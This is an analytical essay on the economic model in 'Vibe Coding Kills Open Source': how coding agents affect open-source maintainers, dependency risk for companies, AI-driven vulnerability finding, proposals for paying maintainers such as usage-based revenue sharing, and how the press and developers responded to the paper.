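Koren and colleagues note in their introduction that someone who builds software through an agent may not know which packages the software contains. Black Duck gives the example of a developer who asks for code to read dates from a file, for which the assistant may import any of several date libraries. A developer who adds a library by hand has at least a moment to ask whether anybody still maintains it. Black Duck argues that developers often lose that moment when the import is inside a block of generated code, though it doesn't measure how often.

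Someone using an agent is also less likely to see a warning. The maintainers of Ingress NGINX publicly asked for help for years, but these appeals mostly reach people who follow the project. Kubernetes warned in January that companies might not know they were affected until they were "compromised", because their existing systems would keep working.

But companies overlooked their dependencies long before agents began choosing them. Many had Ingress NGINX only because it came with a Kubernetes service they rented from a cloud provider. Packages installed by an agent normally appear in the same dependency list as those installed by a person. Black Duck identified 84 percent of components automatically from such lists and from package managers. An agent could also check for an active maintainer every time it installs a package, which few people do.

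Code that an agent copies into a program is harder to trace than a package it installs. The other 16 percent of components in Black Duck's audits were added in ways like this, including as copied files and as snippets from websites or AI assistants. If the original project later fixes a bug, the copy is not updated automatically, and the company may not know that the fix applies to its software.

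European law is making this ignorance more expensive. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or devices containing software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about them. From December 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities, including those in open-source components, throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. They must also list the product's components, but the list only has to include direct dependencies, which are a minority of the components in the typical codebase Black Duck examines.

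### How far the model supports the warning

In the model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source", each user picks a single package from many substitutes, so the model can't show how the failure of one package would affect a particular company. If one average package out of 50 disappeared, users' benefit would fall by only about 1.3 percent at the paper's parameter values, because they could choose from the other 49. A company with a running system can't switch so easily. Ingress NGINX, for example, had many alternatives, but switching to any of them required further changes.

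A company also needs all the components of an application to work together, so its risk grows with the number of components. If each component had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its last maintainer in a given year, an application with 1,180 components would have about 1.2 such losses a year on average, and 2.4 if the chance doubled. These odds are hypothetical, and not every loss would do harm, but a small change in how often maintainers quit could matter more to companies than the model suggests.

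The model may also exaggerate the danger because it leaves out enterprise software, and large enterprises buy most open-source services. A project that earns its income from support contracts could keep it even if agents did all the installing.

But such spending may not reach the people who maintain the code. Cabouly complained in a blog post that every major cloud provider had built paid Kubernetes services on Ingress NGINX while one or two people maintained it in their free time. So even when large companies spend money on services, the packages they depend on may not be safe.

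The model's packages also differ only in quality, but it matters a lot to companies whether a package is hidden infrastructure like curl or a visible product like Tailwind. Infrastructure failures can do the most damage, though the paper's mechanism hardly affects infrastructure. Its maintainers are more exposed to long-standing problems, such as a lack of volunteers, and to the flood of security reports.

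Companies may be most at risk from packages between these extremes. Many programs need these packages, and their maintainers relied on some direct contact with users, but no single company values them enough to rescue them as Shopify rescued Tailwind.

### Can AI do the maintenance?

Companies would have much less to fear if AI could take over from maintainers who leave, and AI is already very good at finding flaws. depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* describes how an AI system found the NGINX flaw without human help after it had gone unnoticed for 18 years. HeroDevs says the system took about six hours.

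Fixing what AI finds has been much slower. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after seven months, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could count only 217 vulnerabilities that had led to fixes, out of thousands reported. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most about 11 percent. The true share could be higher, since projects may have fixed some flaws without announcing it, but the backlog is clearly large.

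Checking the findings accounts for some of the delay. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which AI produced thousands of raw findings for six open-source projects. The companies reduced these to 99 checked reports before sending them privately to maintainers. This moves work away from volunteers, but somebody still has to pay for the checking.

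AI can also propose fixes. Anthropic's free scanner sends them to maintainers with its reports, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. But a project without a maintainer might accept a harmful change, such as one recommended to curl that would have created a vulnerability.

Companies can remain exposed to a security flaw even after someone has written a patch, because developers usually make repairs first in a project's main branch, the working copy of its code, while companies install released versions. On the podcast Open Source Security, Josh Bressers and Roi Nisimi discussed Nisimi's search for security fixes that are in the main branch but missing from a release (*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*).

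Companies are also slow to install updates. Only 7 percent of the components in Black Duck's audits were the latest version, and 41 percent were at least ten versions behind. More than a quarter of codebases contained flaws in jQuery, a once ubiquitous JavaScript package, although patches had been available for years. Much of the risk in commercial software therefore exists even where maintainers have done their job.

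These delays are becoming more dangerous. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which leaves projects less time to release a fix (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). A visible change in a project's main branch could be such a clue.

A company could have its own agent maintain a private copy of an abandoned package. For the NGINX flaw, the agent could adapt the fix in NGINX to Ingress NGINX and run the tests. That might be much cheaper than migrating to another product, at least as a stopgap. But it would leave the weaknesses in the design, and someone would still have to decide whether to remove an unsafe feature that the company's systems rely on. At a company like Cabouly's, that person would also have to get the change through the approval process for medical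 devices.

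## Proposals for paying maintainers

When a package is abandoned, hundreds of companies may each pay for an agent to make the same repairs. Paying the original maintainer would usually cost them less in total, but each company does better if the others pay. Koren and colleagues end their paper with three ways to fund maintainers despite this incentive.

The table below summarises them using the vibe discount, ρ, and the share of the old reward that doesn't depend on use, α.

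| Proposal | Who pays | What the payment depends on | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | AI coding services | How often agents load the package | Lower ρ |
| Direct transfers | Foundations, governments, companies, donors | The giver's decision | Higher α, or a lower cost of building (Φ) |
| Other income | Business customers, AI companies | Licences, services or access fees | Higher α, or lower ρ if AI companies pay per use |

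None of these proposals would end the free use of open-source packages. Masiero's article for the German technology site heise, *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, begins by incorrectly stating that the study proposes making open-source software available only for a fee. The article later describes a paid model that distributes revenue to maintainers and contributors, which is closer to the paper's revenue-sharing plan. Under that plan, however, the money comes from AI subscriptions, and anyone can still download the packages for free.

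### A "Spotify for open source"

Koren and colleagues want AI coding services to pay for the packages their agents load the way Spotify pays for music, out of subscription revenue and according to how often each one is used. They argue that this would be cheap to set up, because the services already count tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls and package downloads. An audited record of loaded packages would also reveal little about individual users.

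The authors write that the plan would reduce ρ towards zero. The size of the reduction would depend on how much revenue the services shared, and the authors don't propose a percentage.

Suppose a service has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and it shares 5 percent of this revenue, or $12 million a year. Its agents build a million projects a year, and each project loads 60 packages. The service counts a package once per project, so each load earns 20 cents. (All these numbers are invented.)

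| Package | Projects that load it | Payment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 900,000 | $180,000 |
| Middling | 20,000 | $4,000 |
| New | 50 | $10 |

The largest payment is $15,000 a month. Before its layoffs, Tailwind's monthly revenue was falling by about that much every month, so the payment would have offset one month's decline. Real pools could be larger. Replit, whose agent builds apps from typed descriptions, expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, according to Platformer. Five percent of that would create a pool of $50 million a year, and the dominant package would receive $750,000 a year if its share of the pool stayed the same.

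Hackaday finds the comparison with Spotify "painfully apt", because about 80 percent of the artists there get few plays and earn almost nothing. It expects the same for packages that were uncommon in the models' training data.

Attention was already very unequal, and a package with 50 users never brought its maintainer much, so unequal payments alone are not a new problem. A single package can't take much of the pool, because every project loads many others. In the example, a package that every project loaded would get $200,000, or 1.7 percent of the pool. Hackaday's objection is much stronger if agents choose from a narrower range of packages than people did. If every project loaded nearly the same 60 packages, the maintainers of new ones would get almost nothing, however large the pool.

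The services could reserve some money for newcomers, but they would have to decide who qualifies. In 2026, npm was gaining more than 10,000 packages with at least 100 weekly downloads each month. Dividing a fifth of the example's pool equally among a year's worth of such packages would give each about $20. That is too little to support a serious project, but it might attract people who can use an agent to publish hundreds of packages.

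Cheating is another problem. Shen and colleagues inflated packages' download counts for their experiment, so outsiders can do it. Counting only what agents load for paying subscribers would make cheating more expensive, but it could still be profitable. In the example, a subscriber paying $20 could have an agent start 1,000 tiny projects in a month, each loading the subscriber's own package, and collect about $200.

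The service could prevent this by dividing each subscriber's own $1 monthly contribution among the packages that subscriber's agents loaded. A cheat could then never recover more than $1 of each $20.

Deciding how to credit indirect dependencies is harder. Suppose that agents in the example request only 15 of the 60 packages in each project, and npm fetches the rest because those 15 depend on them. If only requested packages earn money, each request is worth 80 cents. A middling package that agents always request by name would get $16,000, while one that is only ever fetched as a dependency would get nothing. This rule would exclude much of the infrastructure that companies most depend on. But if every fetched package earns the same amount, developers can increase their income by splitting one package into ten.

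An agent can also copy what a package does without installing it. *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (Whitacre, 2026) reports that Steve Faulkner of Cloudflare rebuilt all of Next.js in a week. A pool based on loaded packages would pay the makers of Next.js nothing for websites that use the replacement. Bleasel mentions the term "slop fork" for a copy that an agent makes by working from a project's tests. Malte Ubl used the term when tldraw was considering hiding its tests.

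Charging a service a fee each time its agents load a package could encourage such copying, because the service would save money whenever an agent wrote the code itself. A service that shared a fixed percentage of its revenue wouldn't have this incentive, since it would pay the same amount however many packages its agents loaded.

The largest obstacle is probably competition between AI companies. A service that gives away 5 percent of its revenue has to charge more or earn less than a rival that gives away nothing, and the rival's agents can use the same packages. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies would have to coordinate, and write that the plan needs no new technology. A couple of years earlier, Whitacre had made a similar proposal, that large cloud providers add a line for open source to their invoices. After discussing it with candidate companies, Whitacre concluded that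 "coordination and will" are "quite costly". Even an agreement among all the large services would collect nothing from people who run a freely available model on their own computers, because they pay no subscription.

*Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026) proposes that package registries charge companies for supplying packages and automatically pass part of the money to maintainers. It argues that thirty years of voluntary schemes have failed because asking for money doesn't scale, and that companies already pay firms such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype to supply them with packages.

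This plan needs a few registries to agree, rather than every AI company. Registries can also see indirect dependencies and downloads by people who don't use agents. But they can't see code that an agent has copied, or how often a company reuses a package it downloaded once. And because open-source licences allow anyone to redistribute the packages, a free registry could offer the same ones. Companies would keep paying only if the original registry gave them something extra, such as reliability or security checks.

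### Grants, sponsorship and staff time

Direct transfers don't require counting usage. A foundation can support a project it considers important even if nobody visits the project's website. Koren and colleagues also classify GitHub Sponsors and npm's funding links as direct transfers, but these protect maintainers less well because someone whose agent installed a package may not know its name.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites an estimate that organisations already contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source. The estimate comes from the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), a survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and university researchers. Of the 501 people who responded on behalf of organisations, 159 gave enough information for the researchers to estimate a contribution. Those contributions totalled $1.7 billion a year, of which 86 percent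 was employees' time.

The researchers valued this time by multiplying the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time spent on it, 1,920 working hours a year, and a wage of $45 an hour. One full-time employee is valued at $86,400 a year. The median organisation contributed the equivalent of four full-time employees, and the median cash donation was $175,000.

The survey had mostly reached organisations that contribute a lot, so applying its average to all organisations would have given more than $225 billion, about as much as all software developers in the United States earn. To correct for this, the researchers used the email addresses on public GitHub commits to identify 21,399 organisations whose employees had made at least five commits in a year. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the survey answers, weighted to match the proportions of large and small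 contributors in the GitHub data. They assumed that a tenth of the organisations gave money as well as time. Other assumptions about wages and the number of organisations produce totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

A few answers strongly influence this estimate. One organisation accounts for $622 million, or 43 percent of the value of staff time in the survey. The estimate also depends on which survey question is used. The 47 organisations that directly stated their hours contributed an average of $194,000 in staff time, whereas the researchers' preferred method gives an average of $12.9 million for 112 organisations. The largest contributors may not have stated their hours, but many employers clearly don't know how much they contribute.

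The estimate still gives a rough idea of how far α is from the 84 percent needed in the paper's model at 70 percent adoption if agent users bring in nothing. Nearly all of the $7.7 billion should be independent of website visits. That amount would make up at least 84 percent of maintainers' old reward if attention had been worth no more than about $1.5 billion a year. If the goal is only to keep users from being worse off, attention could have been worth up to about $14 billion a year.

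Boysel and colleagues also cite Korkmaz and colleagues, who estimated US investment in open source at $37.8 billion in 2019, based on developers' work in 7.6 million public repositories. In the model, developers' total reward equals the total cost of their work. If that reward was at least $37.8 billion, the organisations' contributions covered at most about 20 percent of it. At 70 percent adoption, users would then be at least 15 percent worse off than before AI. The two studies measure different things, so the 20 percent figure could be far off, but the error would have to be very large for the true share to reach 84 percent.

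Little of this support goes directly to independent maintainers. Organisations most often contribute code to repositories they manage themselves. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million in direct payments made by the survey's respondents. Of this, 57 percent went to contractors, 37 percent to foundations, projects and communities, and 4 percent, or about $6.5 million, to maintainers.

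Some donors also prefer new features to upkeep. One organisation said in the survey that it always struggled to fund basic maintenance of its popular tools. In the model, help with upkeep increases the number of packages, but help with new features does not. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports that writers for the Association for Computing Machinery similarly warned that year that AI was adding review work while many projects lacked reliable funding.

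### What AI companies and other donors have paid

AI companies have begun to give money to open source, mostly for security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. By comparison, the Linux Foundation says Alpha-Omega had previously made more than 70 grants worth a little over $20 million in total.

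Anthropic has also given $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, mainly to protect users of the PyPI registry from attacks, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The joint grant shows that competing AI companies can pay together, at least when the sum is small for them and they all need the result. But it addresses a different problem from the paper's. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, the grant is meant to help maintainers use AI security tools in their existing work. That should reduce the burden of vulnerability reports, which is part of the sharing cost, but it won't replace the customers or consulting work that maintainers lose when people stop visiting their websites.

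Maintainers can also get free AI subscriptions. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic offered six months of its Claude Max plan to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars or a million npm downloads. OpenAI followed with six months of ChatGPT Pro. Both plans cost $200 a month, so each offer is worth $1,200. A subscription may save a maintainer a lot of work, but it provides no income. Anthropic's thresholds exclude most new projects, though a package that agents download heavily can qualify without many stars.

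Other companies and individuals give money with fewer conditions. *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026) reports that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026. Sentry divides the money among maintainers and foundations.

In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, Hashimoto (2026) announced a family donation, paid over two years, to the organisation behind the Zig programming language. Hashimoto writes that Ghostty exists in large part because of Zig. Hashimoto knows Zig very well, and vibe coding makes that kind of relationship between a programmer and a project rarer. The donation also shows that one direct user can be worth more to a project than thousands of others, whereas in the model every direct user brings the same reward.

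Two newer efforts try to make such support more dependable. The Open Source Pledge asks companies to commit to paying maintainers, and the Open Source Endowment is meant to provide lasting funding. Whitacre, who is involved in both, describes them as relying on social approval. The endowment has an executive director, Jonathan Starr, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). Whitacre's best example of tax funding is the Sovereign Tech Fund, through which the German government supports open-source infrastructure. A government can make everyone contribute, which keeps companies from waiting for each other to pay, but the projects it funds then depend on political budget decisions.

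Paying people for individual contributions has become riskier. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, has ended its paid contributor programme. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, links this to the strain AI-generated code puts on maintainers. curl's bug bounty had already attracted made-up bug reports. A regular grant to someone the project knows doesn't give strangers the same incentive to submit bad work.

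### Licences, services and access fees

The paper's remaining proposal is that maintainers earn money from enterprise licences, API fees and services for developers. Koren and colleagues write that such income can slow the decline but "cannot prevent collapse" if agent users contribute nothing. Their formula gives a more hopeful result for any income that doesn't depend on how people use a package. If a fifth of the old reward didn't depend on use, then at 99 percent adoption developers would release 79 percent fewer packages than before AI, but users would be 73 percent better off.

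Companies can already earn money from open source by selling hosting or support, and many seem to be doing well. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to Linux Foundation research in which 72 percent of commercial open-source companies reported that AI had been good for them on balance. The survey leaves out companies that have closed and projects with no business behind them. A volunteer who maintains a small date-formatting package may have no service to sell.

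API fees have a similar limitation. A maintainer who runs an online service can charge an AI company each time an agent uses it, but most packages run on the user's own computer, where the maintainer cannot meter their use.

Another approach is to offer the same code under two licences. Anyone may use the code for free, but a company that modifies it or offers it as a service must either publish its own code or buy a commercial licence. 0x4d44 explains in *An open and shut case?* that MySQL, a database system, pioneered this model and that MongoDB, Grafana and Redis have also used it.

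AI threatens this source of income because a company that once bought a licence to avoid months of programming might now have an agent rewrite the program in a week. 0x4d44 calls such rewriting "copyright laundering". The program's owner would have to show that the new code was still a copy, which is harder than pointing to identical lines.

Stricter licences have also driven users away. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* gives these examples:

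- In 2017 the Apache Software Foundation banned code under the licence of Facebook's React from its projects because of a patent clause. WordPress announced that it would drop React, and within weeks Facebook switched to the MIT licence.
- In 2021 Elastic restricted the licence of its search software to stop Amazon from selling it as a service. Amazon continued the open version under the name OpenSearch, and Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024.
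- In 2023 HashiCorp made a similar change to Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems. Other developers continued the open version as OpenTofu.

*Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* concludes that software anyone may use for any purpose will keep beating software with restrictions. These projects all had large companies or organisations among their users, so their owners' experience may not apply to small packages that nobody would bother to continue. But agents make it less work to continue a project, so even owners of small projects may find it harder to impose new terms.

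A programmer writing on jmmv.dev after almost 30 years in open source is considering moving from permissive licences to the AGPL, out of worry that agents now let people customise and republish a project with almost no effort. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share its code, but it wouldn't pay the maintainer. The programmer also expects that somebody could follow the licence and still add features faster than the original project.

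A company can also buy the business behind a project, as Shopify did with Tailwind, but few packages are important enough to one company for this to happen.

### How the sums compare with what the model requires

The gifts from the AI companies, Sentry and Hashimoto total $16.9 million, part of it spread over two years. At least $14 million of the total is for security. The 133 organisations that reported their financial contributions in the 2024 survey gave $239 million in one year, so these newer gifts are small even by the standards of open-source funding.

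Nobody has measured how much maintainers earned from attention before AI. For every $1 billion a year they earned, the traditional business model implies a loss of $700 million at 70 percent adoption. For that same $1 billion, maintainers would need about $590 million a year in new income for people to start as many projects as before, or about $250 million to keep users from being worse off. If the whole $16.9 million arrived in one year and replaced lost income, it would meet the higher target only if maintainers had earned no more than $29 million a year from attention, and the lower target only if they had earned no more than $68 million.

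Revenue sharing could raise much more. If AI coding services shared 5 percent of their revenue, they would need to earn about $12 billion a year to provide the $590 million, roughly twelve times the revenue Replit expects. An endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would need about $12 billion in capital to provide the same amount.

In the model, money can fully replace recognition. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sold designs or support, but less so for someone who published code to be noticed. The *Financial Times* wouldn't have learned from a usage-based payment that Learner made the river tool.

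## How the press, developers and researchers responded

The paper quickly found a large audience. Koren gave an interview to The Register, a technology news site. Readers of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, left about 300 comments, and a summary posted on Slashdot, a similar site, on 3 February 2026 drew another 106. Much of the coverage repeated the title and presented a conditional prediction as something researchers had already observed.

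### What Koren told The Register

PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* quotes the interview at length. Koren said that "high-quality projects can still thrive" and that large ones wouldn't disappear overnight. But Koren expected new projects to struggle to find their first users (the "cold start problem") and said maintainers of marginally successful ones might lose motivation.

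This is much milder than the title, and the model supports only part of it. In the model's long run, at 70 percent adoption and the paper's main parameter values, a released package of a given quality earns about 8 percent more than before AI. It earns only 30 percent as much per user, but it has about 3.6 times as many users because it has far fewer rivals. A good project can therefore thrive if somebody builds it. But developers build 74 percent fewer projects, and because quality is random in the model, the number of outstanding projects also falls by 74 percent.

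A Slashdot reader explained the cold start problem better than the paper does. The reader said that successful projects, including Linux, usually began as unfinished programs that a few people tried because they looked interesting, and that an agent picking packages for somebody else has no reason to do that. The paper's model omits the problem by assuming that every user considers every released package from the outset.

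Koren also said that "the proverbial 'random person in Nebraska' may give up". The phrase comes from an xkcd webcomic that shows all modern digital infrastructure as a tower resting on one small block, which this person has maintained without thanks since 2003. The example is odd because the paper's mechanism should affect this person less than most maintainers, since someone whom nobody thanks has little attention to lose.

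### Predictions reported as findings

404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* opens by saying that this is happening "faster than anyone predicted". The January manuscript reports no measured fall in the number or quality of open-source projects. It argues that a decline could be rapid, but it bases this on a model that doesn't specify how long a decline would take.

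TechCentral, a South African technology site, reported that the paper "found" that vibe coding makes developers engage less deeply with code, documentation and each other. This wording would mislead readers, because Koren and colleagues assume this effect in their model, and it is the premise that most needs evidence. They offer the Stack Overflow and Tailwind figures as support for it, then work out what would follow if users who go through agents brought maintainers nothing.

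SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* strays further from the manuscript. SlashGear reports that the authors found that AI mines open-source repositories without contributing anything new. The manuscript doesn't study this, and in its short-run theorem, AI leads developers to build more projects. SlashGear seems to have confused the packages that agents install with the code that models learn from.

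Other outlets were more careful. InfoQ, in a February article quoted on the website Ftrain, wrote that "the model predicts declining software availability and quality" and included the condition that projects depend on user engagement. PC Gamer printed the abstract's conditional sentence in full, though just after reporting that, according to the paper, vibe coding is "actively damaging" developers. Masiero's article for heise, despite its mistake about paid software, correctly limited the decline to maintainers motivated only by contact with users.

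Slashdot described the mechanism well but didn't mention that the 84 percent figure assumes 70 percent adoption and is the level needed to keep the number of new projects from falling. Its readers could easily conclude that saving open source requires 84 percent, when 35 percent would be enough to protect users.

In July, Learner discussed the paper in a long *Financial Times* magazine article about the strain AI tools put on open-source maintainers. Learner quoted the conclusion with its condition and, unlike many others, treated the flood of bad AI-generated contributions as a separate problem. Learner also reported "large increases" in downloads for packages that AI models often recommend. This needn't conflict with Koren's earlier figure of 3 to 5 percent. That figure was for each additional website in the experiment, so an often recommended package could gain far more.

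Hackaday also cited studies that the paper doesn't use, including one in which AI tools made developers 19 percent slower and a report that programmers using GitHub Copilot produced 41 percent more bugs. If AI tools don't make developers more productive, the paper's model predicts a worse outcome. If 70 percent of users switched to agents in the mistaken belief that this saved them time, maintainers would lose as much reward as they would if the savings were real, but users would gain nothing. Under the model's formulas, users would be about 60 percent worse off instead of 36 percent.

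Hackaday also noted that the authors still favour AI. In the manuscript, they reject slowing AI adoption because "the benefits are too large", and call for new ways to pay maintainers. Koren told Practical AI in April that he now writes practically no code by hand. Some commenters welcomed the paper as an argument against coding agents, but its authors disagree with that view.

### Whether vibe coding "kills" open source

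The best-argued criticism of the title came from Whitacre, who works on funding for open source. Whitacre accepts that businesses which sell things through their documentation are in trouble, and that Tailwind showed this. But Whitacre sees open source as a way for a community to develop software, which some companies subsidise through a related business. If one kind of business fails, Whitacre argues, the projects can find another subsidy or do without.

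What later happened to Tailwind fits this distinction. Tailwind Labs stopped selling designs to new customers, but the framework continued under Shopify.

The criticism is weaker when applied to the model. Koren and colleagues count job offers, recognition and "other forms of appreciation" as rewards, so they aren't equating open source with a business. A community also needs people to notice the project, and they expect agents to divert that attention.

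Whitacre's main counterexample is OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that Peter Steinberger vibe coded and released under the MIT licence. Within three months it was the fourteenth most popular project on GitHub, with more stars than the official copy of Linux there. Steinberger was moving it to a foundation instead of building a business on it. OpenClaw is good evidence that vibe coding can produce open source that people care about, but it is an application that people choose by name and talk about at meetups, so its developer still gets their attention. The paper's long-run result concerns software that agents choose or install without their users noticing it.

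Developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, were similarly divided on its community forum. One called the paper's argument "only one (valid) side of the story", arguing that experienced volunteers have little time and AI could help them contribute more. Another replied that most people use AI to send in thoughtless issues and pull requests, and described suspending offenders for 24 hours. Both may well be right about the contributors they described, but neither discussed the silent users on whom the paper's model depends.

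Koren argued that a title isn't clickbait if it's true, but that doesn't settle whether this title is true. Even under the traditional business model, with 70 percent adoption, developers still release 30 percent as many packages as before. The headline on Masiero's article, that vibe coding *endangers* the material basis for open-source projects, describes this result better than the paper's title does.

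### Maintainers who don't need an audience

In one of the highest-rated comments on Slashdot, a reader argued that the model describes a minority of open source, because paid support and company contributions are much more common. Another, who was using Firefox on Fedora Linux with the GNOME desktop, thought vibe coding threatened virtually none of that software. A third saw open source as the work of people who write code for themselves and don't mind if others benefit.

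Several readers answered that the money goes to a few large projects, while most projects are small and often have a single developer. Large programs also depend on smaller ones. Firefox, for example, needs the ffmpeg libraries to play many videos.

The authors answer that reward includes any benefit that grows with the number of users, such as pride in having helped a million people. That definition covers many hobbyists, but not someone who would publish the same package even if nobody used it, or an employee whose company wants the code to be public.

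Under the model's formulas, users end up just as badly off as in the paper's theorem even if some developers would publish regardless of audience, because the others release only as much as the reduced reward will support. In the invented example, developers released 50 packages before AI and release 15 at 70 percent adoption. If 10 of the original 50 came from people who would publish regardless, those 10 would remain and keep competing for users. That competition would discourage the other developers, who would release about 4 packages instead of 40.

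This changes once packages that don't need an audience make up more of the supply than the reduced reward could support. The table shows users' benefit at 70 percent adoption for different starting points, assuming these packages stay as good and as numerous as before.

| Share of users before AI whose package didn't need an audience | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|
| Up to 28% | −36% |
| 50% | −6% |
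| 55% | 0 |
| 100% | +49% |

The commenters' objection is therefore serious if they are right about how much open source is of this kind. Nobody has measured the share, and surveys that count unpaid maintainers don't help much, since an unpaid maintainer may still want recognition. But companies pay for the development of many of the most widely used projects, so a share above 28 percent is quite believable. In that case, the paper's prediction about users would be too pessimistic, even if its prediction about developers who want an audience were correct.

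This group might shrink, however. Some Slashdot readers no longer wanted to publish code because AI companies would train models on it. Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, complained to Learner that code programmers shared partly for ideological reasons may now end up in proprietary software. A Hackaday reader who used to enjoy programming at weekends now keeps thinking that an AI model could do the work. But another Hackaday reader, a programmer for over 30 years, had just made a first open-source project with AI's help. These are only anecdotes, but they show that AI can also change the motives of enjoyment and principle, for reasons unrelated to the size of an audience.

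### Custom code instead of shared packages

Benson, the host of Practical AI, reasoned that people invented libraries to cope with complexity, and that an agent might instead write the code a program needs, throw it away, and write it again when the requirements change. A Slashdot reader who already works somewhat like this reported building small programs in a couple of hours and making customised copies of two libraries.

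This objection mainly concerns the claim that users will be worse off. In the model, everyone must pick one of the packages that developers have released, and most of the loss to users comes from having fewer to choose from. If an agent can write a good calendar in ten minutes, users hardly lose anything when most calendar packages disappear. Developers would still share less, as the paper predicts, but partly because people needed shared packages less.

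Koren conceded much of this. Koren had once been keen on MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs, but then found that agents could do the same work by running ordinary commands. Most shared packages might likewise become unnecessary, leaving only a few core libraries. Each of these would matter more and would have to be "really, really properly maintained".

So far, custom versions also tend to rely on the projects they copy. Bleasel describes vinext, a replacement for Next.js that Cloudflare built with AI. In vinext's first week, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities in it, and the security firm Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked users' sessions between requests. vinext has since matured, but its agents follow changes to Next.js every day, so it still benefits from the Next.js team's work.

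Individuals can do the same on a small scale. Willison quotes a prompt by the programmer David Crawshaw that has an agent fetch a project's latest changes every night, reapply the user's own modifications, and check that the program still works. Keeping a private version up to date used to be tedious, which gave people a reason to send their improvements back to the maintainer. That reason largely disappears if an agent does the work. The Slashdot reader with two customised libraries had made the changes public so the maintainers could take them, but had little patience for submitting changes that the maintainers might reject. People who customise code this way still depend on the maintainer as much as before, but have even less contact with them.

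### Whether the code was ever the valuable part

Bleasel argues that AI changes less than people fear, because anyone could always copy open-source code and its value came from elsewhere. Anthropic bought Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, although Bun had no revenue and anyone could copy its code. OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes popular Python tools. Bleasel concludes that both companies were paying for the people. A developer advocate at the database company Neon made a similar point by having AI rebuild the company's web console in half a day for about $100, to show that customers were paying for the service behind it.

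Koren and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this. In their model too, developers earn nothing from the code, and their reward comes from being known to the people who use it. The sales of Bun and Astral were large rewards for developers whose work had become famous, but they are little help to a developer whose package agents install without anyone learning its name. Linux Foundation research that Slashdot reported in November ranked brand and trust, not code, as commercial open-source companies' top competitive strength, and that strength also depends on customers seeing the brand.

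A better counterexample in Bleasel's essay is Supabase, an open-source database that its makers also sell as a hosted service. AI tools now create more than 60 percent of new Supabase databases. Some of these presumably belong to paying customers who never read the documentation, so users can bring in money even when an agent chose the software. The paper's traditional business model assumes such users contribute nothing. This is probably wrong for projects that sell a service, and growing use of agents could even increase their income.

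### How researchers have used the model

Researchers have so far mostly cited the model as theory. Malo and colleagues, for example, used its prediction to argue for measuring whether projects last. Michels and colleagues also present it as theory but treat complaints by curl's maintainers and by Linus Torvalds as real cases of what it describes. curl is a poor match because its maintainers were struggling with too many reports, whereas the model concerns users who never contact maintainers.

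*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) studies how AI-generated contributions affect the sustainability of projects. A March 2026 paper quoted by Learner calls such contributions a tragedy of the commons, in which one person's gain in productivity creates more work for reviewers. Koren and colleagues also describe people who ignore the harm they do to others, but in their paper the harm is that maintainers go unrewarded. Paying maintainers each time an agent uses their package would restore that reward, but it wouldn't reduce the number of bad pull requests and might attract more.

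Other economists have offered little detailed criticism. Developers have mostly disputed the title and the assumptions rather than the algebra, so the mistake about the sharing cost and the gap in the proof of Theorem 1 played little part in the public argument.

Johannes Wachs, who co-wrote the study of AI-written Python functions, has changed his mind about how the decline of Stack Overflow affects AI models. In a 2023 paper, he and his co-authors asked whether the models would get worse as people stopped posting the public answers used to train them. Wachs told Learner that this was the wrong way to think about it, because people still produce such data in private conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from them. The AI companies can therefore see where programmers get stuck with a package. Maintainers used to learn this from programmers' questions and bug reports.
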